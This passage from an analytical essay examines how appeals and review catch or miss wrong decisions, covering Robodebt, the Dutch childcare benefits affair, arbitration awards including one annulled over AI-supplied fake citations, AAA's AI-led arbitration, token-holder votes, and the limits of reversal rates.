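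In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that the time limit ran from the day the state took a person's money. Bauserman's claim was therefore in time, but that of another man in the case, Karl Williams, was still too late. In 2022, the court decided by four votes to three that people could claim damages for this kind of breach of the state constitution. Michigan agreed that October to pay $20 million, seven years after the agency had stopped letting the software make fraud findings alone.

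### The Dutch court that agreed with the tax authority

Appeals failed for a different reason in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Parents reached a court, but it ruled against them. The Dutch tax authority pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and parents pay the rest. If a parent couldn't prove she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. People called this reading of the law "all or nothing".

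Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, of which the state covers 80 per cent. The parent receives €8,000 and owes the nursery the other €2,000, but has receipts for only €1,500 of it. Under a proportional rule, she is entitled to 80 per cent of the €9,500 she can document, which is €7,600, so she must repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she must repay the full €8,000 because of a €500 gap. Over several years the debts could reach tens of thousands of euros, and the affair affected tens of thousands of families.

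To help choose whom to check, the authority used a model that scored applications for risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in the scoring. But a parent flagged by the model would have kept most of her money if the authority had applied a proportional rule. The €8,000 demand came from how lawyers and officials read the statute, not from an error of fact, since everyone might agree that she was missing €500 in receipts.

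Such a parent could win only if a court rejected that reading. The highest court for these cases, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, accepted it for years, holding that the legislation left no room for a partial benefit. These appeals hurt other parents' cases, because each judgment confirmed that the authority was right. On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position, although no change in the statute's wording explained the new reading. It ruled that the law did allow a benefit in proportion to what a parent had paid, and that the authority had to consider whether demanding the full amount back would be disproportionate.

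A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised the judges as well as ministers and officials. It said the administrative courts had for years helped to sustain a harsh practice that the law didn't require. The government resigned the following month. The Division then examined its own record in *Lessons from the Childcare Benefit Cases* (2021) and concluded that it had kept its strict approach for too long. Its chairman apologised to the parents.

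The judges wanted the same rule to apply to everyone and thought that softening it was parliament's job. Those reasons would sound reasonable in most cases, because if a court drops a settled interpretation whenever the result is painful, agencies can't be sure what the law is. But the Division eventually found that the wording allowed a milder interpretation, so it had been choosing the harsh one.

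Dutch parents sometimes won their appeals, but that didn't necessarily help other families either. In March 2017, the month of Carney's first ruling, the Division found for a parent whose payments the authority had stopped during a fraud investigation. Within days, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised managers that the authority had treated families in that investigation wrongly and should compensate them. It took the scandal of the following years to get them compensated.

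### Different failures, different repairs

Publishing appeal rulings would have helped most in Australia, but it would have done little in the Netherlands or Michigan. If Carney's ruling had been public in 2017, recipients and their lawyers could have used it in thousands of cases, and journalists could have asked ministers about it. Dutch parents' defeats at the Council of State were already public. In Michigan, the claimants in the worst position never appealed, so there were no rulings in their cases to publish.

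Longer deadlines and better notices would have been most useful in Michigan. Telephoning claimants there, or adopting a rule that silence can't prove fraud, would probably have prevented more wrong findings than any improvement to the hearing. In Australia, someone who received her notice and replied on time could still get a debt, because the department might reject her explanation and go back to averaging her income.

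The Dutch parents needed judges willing to ask whether the statute required such a result. More accurate data or a reviewer better at finding facts wouldn't have changed the outcome. This also limits merits review, because a reviewer who can replace the decision must still apply the rule as the highest court reads it.

All three agencies made the individual prove something that the agency was better placed to check. The Australian department had the power to ask employers for dates, and Michigan could have asked them which weeks a person had worked. The Dutch authority could have asked the nursery what the parent had paid. Each agency could also start collecting before convincing anyone outside it that the person owed the money. Such an agency gains whenever someone doesn't appeal, whether because she owes the debt or because she never opened the letter.

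### What Australia changed

Kyrou, president of the Administrative Review Tribunal that replaced the old one in 2024, describes five changes that lawmakers designed with Robodebt in mind.

The tribunal must now publish a decision if its president thinks the decision involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy or administration. It can order an agency to attend a hearing, so the department could no longer stay away as it did from Carney's. A new Guidance and Appeals Panel can take a case that raises an important issue, or reconsider one in which the tribunal may have made a material mistake of fact or law. The panel has two or three members, including one of the tribunal's most senior. It hears the case afresh and can accept new evidence. Other tribunal members must take its guidance decisions into account in similar cases, but they aren't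 bound by them as they would be by a court's.

The president must also tell ministers and agencies about systemic issues that appear in the tribunal's cases. The minister or agency then has three months to tell the Administrative Review Council what it will do. The Council, an oversight body that the government stopped funding in 2015 and has now revived, can hold its own inquiry.

Kyrou thinks these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the chosen case on generous terms, as it had avoided one before by not appealing. But the president could have alerted ministers and the Council at the same time, which a settlement with one recipient wouldn't have prevented. His argument is persuasive for Robodebt, where hundreds of decisions pointed to the same legal flaw.

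The new powers have had little use so far. The Administrative Review Tribunal's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) records 18 referrals to the panel by June 2025 and one substantive decision, which concerned the online safety regulator, not benefits. Carney counted 104 published social security decisions at the end of July 2025, about one for every 40 of the 4,358 social security cases the tribunal had finalised by the end of June. Most cases depend on one person's circumstances and needn't be published, so the low share isn't evidence that the tribunal is hiding anything important. But outsiders can't check, because second reviews in social security cases no longer take place in public, so they rely on the tribunal to recognise which rulings matter.

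The Administrative Review Tribunal's *ART Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2025) describes a backlog of more than 110,000 cases. Benefits appeals have moved faster than most. According to the Ombudsman's figures for the old tribunal's last full year, cases against the agency that pays benefits took a median of 16 weeks, compared with 127 weeks for cases against the immigration department. Even so, an agency issuing 20,000 debts a week would issue 320,000 in 16 weeks.

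### The first real test

A difficult case arose before the reforms had started. For decades the benefits agency had used a method called income apportionment when a person's pay period overlapped two benefit fortnights and the agency lacked details of the days worked. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, this method spread a particular pay packet over a short time, so the errors were usually small. A ministerial statement, the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, gives a median affected debt of $330 and calls the method a genuine misinterpretation of the law. It affected up to three million people, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026).

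The department had to decide how to recalculate the debts. In August 2024, in *FTXB*, a senior panel of the old tribunal rejected the department's reading of the rule on when income counts. The department appealed and paused affected cases, but it used its own reading for anyone who wanted a decision straight away. Unlike in 2017, it said so in a public statement.

In his first systemic notice, issued in December 2024, Kyrou asked whether an agency may keep using its own interpretation after the tribunal has rejected it. The Administrative Review Council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry, and its *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025) records that it would write guidance instead. The Council's guidance, *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026), appeared on 23 June 2026, 18 months after Kyrou's notice. It states that an agency may appeal,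 ask for the ruling to be suspended, or pause other cases while it waits, but must otherwise apply the ruling. This would have ruled out the department's conduct during Robodebt.

Six days earlier, the department had won a case over an $806.16 debt owed by Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker. He had received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 and had reported his pay after tax when he should have reported it before tax. His weekly payslips showed how many hours he had worked but not on which days. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) explains that he wanted income left out if officials couldn't tell when he had earned it. The judges unanimously held that officials had to count it in the fortnight when he received it.

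The tribunal can be wrong about the law, and an agency that obeys every ruling at once may cancel debts that people owe. This is a fair objection to automatic compliance but a weak one to the Council's position, because the department could have kept the affected cases on hold until the High Court ruled. A pause would delay the collection of debts that, according to the minister, were already 19 years old on average. If the department collects them under an interpretation of the law that the tribunal has rejected, people who may have no savings bear the risk of a mistake.

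Meanwhile, an Act of December 2025 retrospectively validated calculations that would have been invalid only because they used apportionment, for income earned between 1991 and 2020 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). A person who had been right about apportionment could therefore lose the benefit of being right. People with affected debts can apply for one-off payments of up to $600 per debt, according to the Department of Social Services' *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision* (2026). For many people the payment will exceed the whole debt, but it doesn't depend on anyone working out what they actually owed.

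### What the tribunal has noticed and missed

Kyrou's second notice, issued in 2025, is more encouraging. The tax office was automatically taking people's tax refunds to pay off alleged family benefit debts, even when they had already agreed to a repayment plan. It didn't tell them how to object, and both agencies involved said that taking a refund wasn't a decision the tribunal could review. Kyrou (2026) recounts in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* that a member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern in the case files and escalated it. The Council opened an inquiry in November 2025, which was still under way in July 2026. By then the government had introduced a bill that addresses parts of the problem, according to the Administrative Review Council (2026).

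Kyrou had issued only these two notices by the end of July 2026, though the tribunal finalises more than 65,000 cases a year. The tribunal missed at least one serious fault. Until April 2022, officials had to cancel a jobseeker's payments for certain failures to meet requirements. The law then changed to let officials decide whether to cancel, but the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically. Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected the problem nor referred it to anyone, and that the responsible department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem.

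Agencies could also look for such patterns themselves. The Ombudsman examined how four agencies learned from tribunal cases and found that most had no agency-wide method of using the results to improve decisions. In many cases they sent the tribunal their documents but didn't attend. They paid particularly little attention to cases that settled, although an agency that keeps settling the same complaint probably has a problem to fix.

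Carney concludes that the reforms protect individuals better but still depend too much on people coming forward. He is not optimistic about how they would handle a scheme with all of Robodebt's faults except its illegality. He wants a regulator with the power to inspect automated systems and enforce standards without waiting for complaints. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions, but Carney found too little detail to judge it.

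Joan Pike's case shows why he may be right to worry. Her agency's matching rule is lawful, so a tribunal member who restored her payments would be deciding a fact about one woman's wages and would have no new legal conclusion to publish. Someone would have to see several such cases and connect them, as the registry employee did with the tax refunds. If the agency wrongly matched 1,000 people a year and one in 2,000 of them reached the tribunal, a case like hers would arrive about once every two years.

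## Can a factually wrong arbitration award be undone when AI helped to make it?

An Australian who took a Robodebt demand to the tribunal could have somebody look at her wages afresh, but the loser of an arbitration usually can't get the facts re-examined. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds both sides, and a court will nearly always enforce it even if it thinks the arbitrator got the facts wrong.

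Suppose a supplier sells a builder windows for $60,000, under a contract that reduces the price by $12,000 if they arrive after 30 June. They arrive on 28 June. The arbitrator hears both sides but mistakes the invoice date, 8 July, for the delivery date, and awards the supplier $48,000. She has read the contract correctly and followed the agreed procedure, but her factual error costs the supplier $12,000.

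### Why courts leave an arbitrator's facts alone

The Federal Arbitration Act governs most commercial arbitration in the United States. Section 10 lets a court vacate, or cancel, an award on four grounds: somebody obtained it by corruption, fraud or undue means; the arbitrator was evidently biased or corrupt; the arbitrator committed misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence; or the arbitrator exceeded her powers or failed to produce a definite award.

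A mistake about the delivery date isn't on the list. The supplier could complain of misconduct if the arbitrator had refused to look at the delivery note, but the arbitrator looked at it and misunderstood it. The next section of the Act lets a court correct an obvious miscalculation. That would help if she had subtracted $12,000 from $60,000 and got $38,000, but she subtracted correctly.

The supplier and the builder can't solve this by agreeing to stricter court review. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and the toy company Mattel had agreed that a judge should vacate their award if the arbitrator's findings of fact lacked substantial evidence or the conclusions of law were wrong. The Supreme Court held that parties can't add to the Act's grounds for vacating an award. Dykema's *The New AAA/ICDR Appellate Rules Need Careful Consideration* notes that Texas courts have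 given parties more freedom to widen review, though how much more is unsettled.

Judges defend this restraint on the ground that the parties agreed to arbitrate instead of going to court. If a court could reopen every finding, arbitration would become the first stage of a lawsuit, and the parties would pay for both. The supplier did choose arbitration, and it became clearer in December 2025 how far a court will hold him to that choice.

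### The forgotten fee agreement

Jennifer Gates worked as a loan officer for VIP Mortgage until 2022, then brought an arbitration claim for unpaid overtime. VIP made counterclaims, which the two sides later settled. In April 2023 the arbitrator approved the settlement terms, under which each side would pay its own legal fees for the counterclaims.

Fourteen months later, after the arbitrator had ruled for Gates on overtime, the two sides argued about her legal fees. VIP objected to the amount but never mentioned the settlement. The arbitrator lowered the lawyers' hourly rate and awarded most of the rest, without separating the hours they had spent on the counterclaims. The total award, including overtime, was $650,805.41. Nobody suggested that AI had helped to make the award.

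In *VIP Mortgage Incorporated v. Jennifer Gates* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an arbitration award even though it accepted that the arbitrator had made a decisive factual error. She had forgotten an agreement, and would have ruled for VIP on the disputed fees if she had remembered it.

Its reasoning starts from the ground of exceeding powers. The Ninth Circuit treats an arbitrator as exceeding her powers if her award is completely irrational or shows "manifest disregard" of the law, which means that she knew the law and ignored it. Courts disagree about whether manifest disregard is a valid ground at all, and according to Law360 (2026), the Supreme Court declined in January 2026 to settle the question. For facts, the Ninth Circuit allows only a narrow exception, which it calls "legally dispositive facts". VIP had to show two things:

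1. The arbitrator's mistake about the fact settled a legal issue that the two sides disputed.
2. Neither side disputed the fact, and it was so plain that she can't have been unaware of it when she ruled on that issue.

VIP met the first condition but not the second. The judges concluded that the arbitrator had probably just forgotten the agreement, because more than a year had passed, the counterclaim fees were a minor matter, and nobody had reminded her of it. They contrasted her with an arbitrator in a 1982 case who reinstated a postal worker after finding that he hadn't taken part in a strike, although everyone agreed that he had. That arbitrator knew the truth and disregarded it because he thought dismissal was too harsh.

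The exception therefore covers an arbitrator who deliberately ignores a fact, but not one who makes an honest mistake, however costly. The window supplier would lose for the same reason. The delivery date decided who got $12,000, but the arbitrator sincerely believed it was 8 July. If she had taken that date from an AI summary, she would have believed it just as sincerely, so under this test a more convincing software mistake makes the award harder to undo.

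The ruling is defensible on its own facts, because it put the burden on the side that could easily have corrected the mistake. VIP had lawyers and a copy of the agreement, and a single sentence in its brief would have prevented the error. But this reasoning doesn't apply if a false date first appears in the final award, because the supplier had no earlier chance to object to it.

### The invented authorities in Quebec

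Four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a judge in Montreal cancelled an award that was more likely to be correct than the one in that case. Centre de Santé Osman, which houses adults who need care, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority for a period when it had beds available but was not paid. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but Osman's association, ARIHQ, did not send notice until August 2024. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

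Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. They first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because Quebec's Civil Code forbids people to agree on a limitation period different from the one in the law, which here was three years. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court rejected this argument without holding that the arbitrator was right. He explained that a court asked to annul an award may not review the merits. Even a mistake about a mandatory law isn't enough, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles of public policy. This result did not, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

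Their other argument succeeded. Jeanniot had supported his reasoning with a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, the three case numbers led to unrelated decisions, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award didn't exist. He relied on no other authorities except those in his summaries of each side's arguments. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably handed part of his decision to a generative AI tool. The parties had picked Jeanniot from a list of ten names and were entitled to his judgment, so the arbitration hadn't followed the agreed procedure. The judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose another arbitrator.

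Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. He said he drafted the award himself, from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and afterwards asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities. He admitted that he hadn't checked them and said he had trusted the service in good faith.

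If that is true, the software didn't decide the case and the judge's inference about delegation goes too far, but annulment might still be justified. Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. A tool that supplies made-up support for whatever the arbitrator has already written removes that test. Real research might have turned up disagreement, and the judgment mentions an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently.

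Sheehan stressed that he wasn't condemning every award with a bad citation. A court has to consider how serious the breach was and how it affected the award, so one false reference on a side issue might not matter.

### An error that survived and a result that fell

VIP had to pay fees that both sides had agreed it wouldn't owe, and the judges who upheld the award knew this. Osman got a new arbitration even though the judge had found nothing in the result that he could disturb. The two courts applied different laws to different errors, invented material about legal authorities in Montreal and a forgotten fact in Gates's case. But each court said it couldn't correct errors on the merits, which explains both outcomes better than any difference in how much the judges cared about accuracy.

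A court that can't decide whether an award is correct also can't use its correctness to excuse a bad process. Sheehan noted that a decision without errors might survive a breach like Jeanniot's on an ordinary appeal or in judicial review of a public body, but he was hearing neither. The rule that normally protects arbitrators from second-guessing therefore prevented him from settling the matter by finding that the 90-day limit was correctly applied.

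Osman may have won very little, because the next arbitrator will have the same agreement and the same gap of nearly three years between refusal and notice to consider. That arbitrator could dismiss the claim again, this time citing genuine authorities.

Courts elsewhere might ask for more proof that the breach mattered. According to Mayer Brown, a party in England must show that an irregularity caused substantial injustice, meaning that the arbitrator might well have decided differently without it. In France, only a natural person can be an arbitrator, so a party could attack an award by showing that AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator who signed it. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the Montreal ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an AI-drafted award. It adds that the Quebec provision closely follows the main treaty on enforcing foreign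 awards and a model law that many countries have copied, which makes the ruling more likely to influence judges abroad.

None of this would help the window supplier much. A non-existent court case is easy to expose because anyone can search for it, and a human arbitrator is unlikely to invent five of them. A wrong date looks like an ordinary mistake. Even in Montreal, the supplier could use the date only as evidence that software had done the arbitrator's job, and one misread invoice is weak evidence of that.

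### LaPaglia v. Valve

One American case concerned false facts that AI had allegedly put into an award. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration claim against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store. His *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* gave three reasons for cancelling the award, including that the arbitrator had combined his case with 22 others. The argument that attracted attention was that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

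According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the award contained statements about the game platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China, none of which LaPaglia could find in the record. The arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past, and had said he wanted to finish before a trip. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays.

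This is weak evidence of AI use, because a diligent person can write 29 pages in 15 days and arbitrators were bringing in outside knowledge long before chatbots existed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) calls the claim doubtful partly because LaPaglia relied on ChatGPT's output that the award was probably AI-generated. The complaint about the record is stronger, and would be fair whether a person or AI wrote the passage. If an arbitrator relies on a fact that neither side raised, neither side has had a chance to show that it is false.

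In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without considering any of this. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts power to hear such a case, and that a judge may not look through the petition to the underlying dispute to find that power. LaPaglia needed either a question of federal law in the petition itself or a dispute between citizens of different states worth more than $75,000. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that he had neither. Most consumer disputes are worth far less than $75,000, so people with small claims will usually have to take such challenges to state courts.

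### Where the AI arbitrator could catch a mistake

LaPaglia's arbitrator came from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations. In November 2025 the AAA began offering a service in which AI openly does much of the work. The service first covered two-party construction disputes without live witnesses, and has since added commercial disputes of the same kind. Under the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which a human arbitrator then reviews, revises where needed and issues. If the supplier and the builder used the service, their case would go through these steps.

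1. Both sides opt in. The supplier pays $2,500, which he gets back if the builder refuses. They can also agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, in which case a wrong date would bind nobody.
2. Each side sends in its arguments and documents, normally with ten business days for each turn. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit. This should keep out the kind of outside facts LaPaglia complained about, but it also means that the supplier loses his best evidence if he forgets to attach the delivery note.
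3. The AI summarises the claims, the evidence and the law, and draws up an account of the case with a timeline. The parties check these and comment. If the timeline gives 8 July as the delivery date, the supplier can point to the delivery note. This is his best chance to correct it, and he is the person most likely to notice.
4. The AI identifies and analyses the main issues, with the human arbitrator commenting as it goes, and then drafts an award. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. If the timeline was right but the draft uses the invoice date anyway, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake.
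5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, which is due within five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties then have ten business days to ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the arbitrator accepted 28 June and somebody typed 8 July, she can fix it. If she believed it was 8 July, the rules forbid her to change her mind.

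The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says that if the AI "gets it wrong", the human arbitrator must detect and correct the problem before issuing the award. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of software output, who tend to accept what they are shown. How well people check AI drafts is a question for experiments, but the AAA's shorter timetable doesn't make checking easier. The AAA advertises cases that finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less, but neither figure measures how often the awards are correct.

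The parties' check is a real safeguard, and better than anything Pike's agency offered her. But it covers only the AI's understanding of the documents, not the conclusions the AI then draws from them. If the parties were also shown a draft award, the supplier could spot a false finding within minutes. The AAA could limit comments to factual statements that a document in the file contradicts, since it might reasonably fear that the losing side would otherwise reargue the whole case.

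The argument that succeeded in Montreal would also be harder to make under these rules. Osman never agreed to any role for AI, whereas the supplier has agreed that AI will decide first. The supplier could still object if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, since the rules promise a human review. But the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify in any related lawsuit, so it is hard to see how the supplier would prove it.

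### Appealing to other arbitrators

Since parties can't give a federal court wider powers of review, some give those powers to a second group of arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013) allow appeals on two grounds: material and prejudicial errors of law, and "clearly erroneous" findings of fact. A panel, normally of three, reviews the case on paper in about three months. It either adopts the award or replaces it with its own, but can't send the case back. The panel's decision becomes the final award, so the parties get one review of the facts without asking a court for the wider review that *Hall Street* forbids.

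This is the remedy the supplier needs. If the panel applies the clear-error standard as American appeal judges do, a delivery note dated 28 June should be enough once the arbitrators compare it with the invoice.

It is less certain that he can use these rules after an AI-led arbitration. They apply to any award made "under the auspices" of the AAA if the parties have agreed to an appeal, and a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster signs every AI-led award, so on that wording he can appeal. But the AAA wrote the appeal rules twelve years before it launched the AI service, and its AI-led rules don't mention appeals. The appeal rules also refer throughout to evidence from the arbitration hearing, and an AI-led case has no hearing. The AAA's model appeal clause calls for an award with reasons, but the AI's draft contains only "brief reasoning", which may not show where the arbitrator got her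 date. The AAA could settle the question by adding a sentence to either set of rules. Until it does, a careful supplier would put the right to appeal in the contract and state that it covers AI-led awards.

He would have to do so in advance, because a builder who has already won has no reason to agree to an appeal. Cost is another obstacle. The supplier is trying to recover $12,000, but he would have to pay a non-refundable appeal fee of $6,000, plus the panel and his lawyer. The panel may order the builder to bear some of the cost, but the supplier has to risk the money first. Carlton Fields quotes the AAA's president at the time as saying that the association developed the rules for "large, complex cases". The AI service is for simpler ones, so its users are less likely to find an appeal worth paying for. The rules also exclude standard-form consumer contracts, which probably rules out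 disputes like LaPaglia's.

Even VIP Mortgage, with far more at stake, might have lost such an appeal, because the panel considers only what the parties raised the first time. The fee agreement was in the arbitrator's file, but VIP hadn't relied on it when the two sides argued about fees, so Gates could have objected that it was too late to do so.

### When token holders vote on the facts

Some online systems replace the arbitrator with a vote. Kleros, which began deciding disputes in 2018, asks people to deposit its digital tokens for a chance to serve as jurors. Software picks jurors at random, with better odds for those who deposit more. The jurors look at the evidence and vote. Those who side with the eventual majority earn fees, and the others lose some of their deposit. The party that loses the case can appeal to a larger jury, at a higher price each time.

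This builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking. When he asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, many chose Grand Central Station. If each juror wants to give the same answer as jurors she can't consult, the truth is an obvious choice. Kleros's decisions can also have legal force. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award in a rent dispute where the arbitrator had taken his answer from Kleros jurors.

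UMA uses a similar vote to settle bets on Polymarket, a website where people buy shares that pay a dollar if some event happens. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a couple of hours, it stands. If challenges continue, the question goes to holders of UMA's tokens, who vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Each token is one vote, so a person with a million tokens outvotes 900 people with a thousand each. Voters on the losing side forfeit a small part of their tokens.

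In early 2025, people bet about $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. In late March, UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes", although the two governments had signed nothing. They signed a deal on 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own published clarification, but refused refunds, saying the market hadn't failed. Some users accused one large holder of casting about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts. Others thought the large voters had no stake in the bet and had simply backed the answer they expected to win.

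Either explanation shows how the incentives can fail. Suppose a woman holds a million tokens worth a dollar each, and voters on the losing side lose 0.1% of their tokens. An honest vote on the losing side costs her $1,000. If she also owns shares that pay $50,000 on a false answer, and her tokens might tip the vote, she has a good reason to vote for that answer. Even without a bet, she can expect to save $1,000 by voting for a false answer that she thinks everyone else will choose. Schelling's strangers didn't have this problem because they only wanted to meet, and Grand Central served that purpose even if another station would have been more sensible.

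The Ukrainian case is harder to classify than a misread delivery date, because everyone knew what had happened. In late February, officials had reported agreement on the terms, but the signing collapsed after Presidents Trump and Zelensky argued in the White House. A voter could say that Ukraine had "agreed" and then failed to sign. If so, the mistake was in applying the market's rules, which Polymarket had tried to clarify, and wasn't strictly an error of fact.

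Even if the bettors accepted UMA's vote as the way to settle the question, its result could still be wrong, because they had bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal by the end of March. If they had bet on how token holders would vote, whatever the vote produced would have been correct. The vote would then be like the bets Rawls uses to illustrate pure procedural justice, where no right answer exists apart from the procedure. UMA's vote decided who got paid, but it couldn't change what Ukraine had done, just as an arbitrator's finding that windows arrived in July can't change when they arrived.

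Polymarket had acted on the same distinction in June 2024. It decided that UMA's voters had wrongly answered a question about whether Trump's son Barron was involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, and it compensated the people who had bet that he was.

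## What do reversal rates show about how often decisions are wrong?

Polymarket could tell that UMA's voters had got the Barron Trump question wrong because it looked into the question itself. Most institutions publish a less informative figure, the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changed. This can differ from the error rate across all decisions. If Joan Pike's agency reversed eight in ten appealed decisions, it wouldn't follow that eight in ten of all its decisions were wrong, because most people might never have appealed.

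Some of the fullest figures come from Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount for each older or disabled person they cover. The insurers require advance approval, known as prior authorisation, for many expensive treatments. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

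### From 9.3 to 97.8 per cent

Those percentages work out to about 471,500 appeals and 380,500 reversals. Insurers reversed 9.3 per cent of all denials on appeal and upheld another 2.2 per cent. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5 per cent, or about 3.6 million. The share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if none of the unappealed denials was wrong, to 97.8 per cent, if all of them were.

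The same calculation works for any appeal system:

share of decisions that were wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Here *a* is the share of decisions that people appealed, *r* is the reversal rate, and *u* is the share of unappealed decisions that were wrong. KFF's figures give *a* and *r* but not *u*. If one in ten unappealed denials was wrong, about 18 per cent of all denials were wrong. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, that share would be 80.7 per cent.

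A higher reversal rate would not narrow the range, because the distance between the bounds is always the share that nobody appealed. If the insurers had reversed every appealed decision, the range would run from 11.5 to 100 per cent.

Both bounds assume that reviewers decided every appeal correctly. They also count a partial reversal as a whole error. If a fifth of the reversals went to patients who didn't qualify for the treatment, the lower bound drops to 7.4 per cent. Without any assumption about how accurate the reviewers were, the figures are consistent with any error rate.

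The US Supreme Court dealt with a version of this problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the disability benefits case. The two sides cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent. The higher figure covered only people who had lost an internal reconsideration and appealed further. Reversals at all stages came to 12.2 per cent of all benefit denials, including those nobody challenged. About three-quarters of these reversals happened at the reconsideration stage, which typically took two months, and excluding them gave the 3.3 per cent figure. The Court described 12.2 per cent as the overall rate of error, but that is true only if everyone who did not challenge the decision had rightly lost their benefits.

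The insurers' reversal rate also depends on the base. Their 380,500 reversals are 80.7 per cent of appeals, 9.3 per cent of denials and 0.7 per cent of the 52.8 million requests.

The reversal rate for 2025 looks lower, at 67 per cent according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), but it may not be comparable with the 2024 figure. KFF based the 2024 figure on counts that insurers had to file with the government, while for 2025 it collected percentages from the websites of six large insurers, whose reports covered 69 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. The 2025 appeal figures leave out urgent requests. Some insurers may also have combined internal appeals with later outside ones, since the official guidance to do so seems to date only from early 2026.

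KFF had to weight the 2025 percentages by membership, because insurers didn't have to say how many appeals they received. If two insurers have equal numbers of members, and one reverses 90 per cent of 10,000 appeals while the other reverses 40 per cent of 1,000, the average weighted by membership is 65 per cent, although together they reversed 85 per cent of the appeals. A similar effect may explain part of the drop. Kaiser Permanente, whose members appealed only 1.6 per cent of its denials in 2024, reversed only 40 per cent of appeals in 2025. Nobody can calculate bounds for 2025 either, because the insurers' percentages don't include the share of denials that patients appealed.

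### Why a reversal may not mean an error

We don't know whether unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones, which is the simplest guess about *u*. They could easily be wrong less often, because a doctor who knows that a request was weak may not bother to appeal. But a very ill patient with no family to help may accept a denial that is plainly wrong. *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, from the advocacy group Medicare Rights Center, reports that people who appeal the denial of a nursing stay wait about six days for an answer. The reversal rate leaves out patients who go home because they can't face another six days in hospital.

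An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still believes was right. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that losing there damages the insurer's star rating, a public score for quality. If few patients appeal, an insurer might prefer to give in to those who do.

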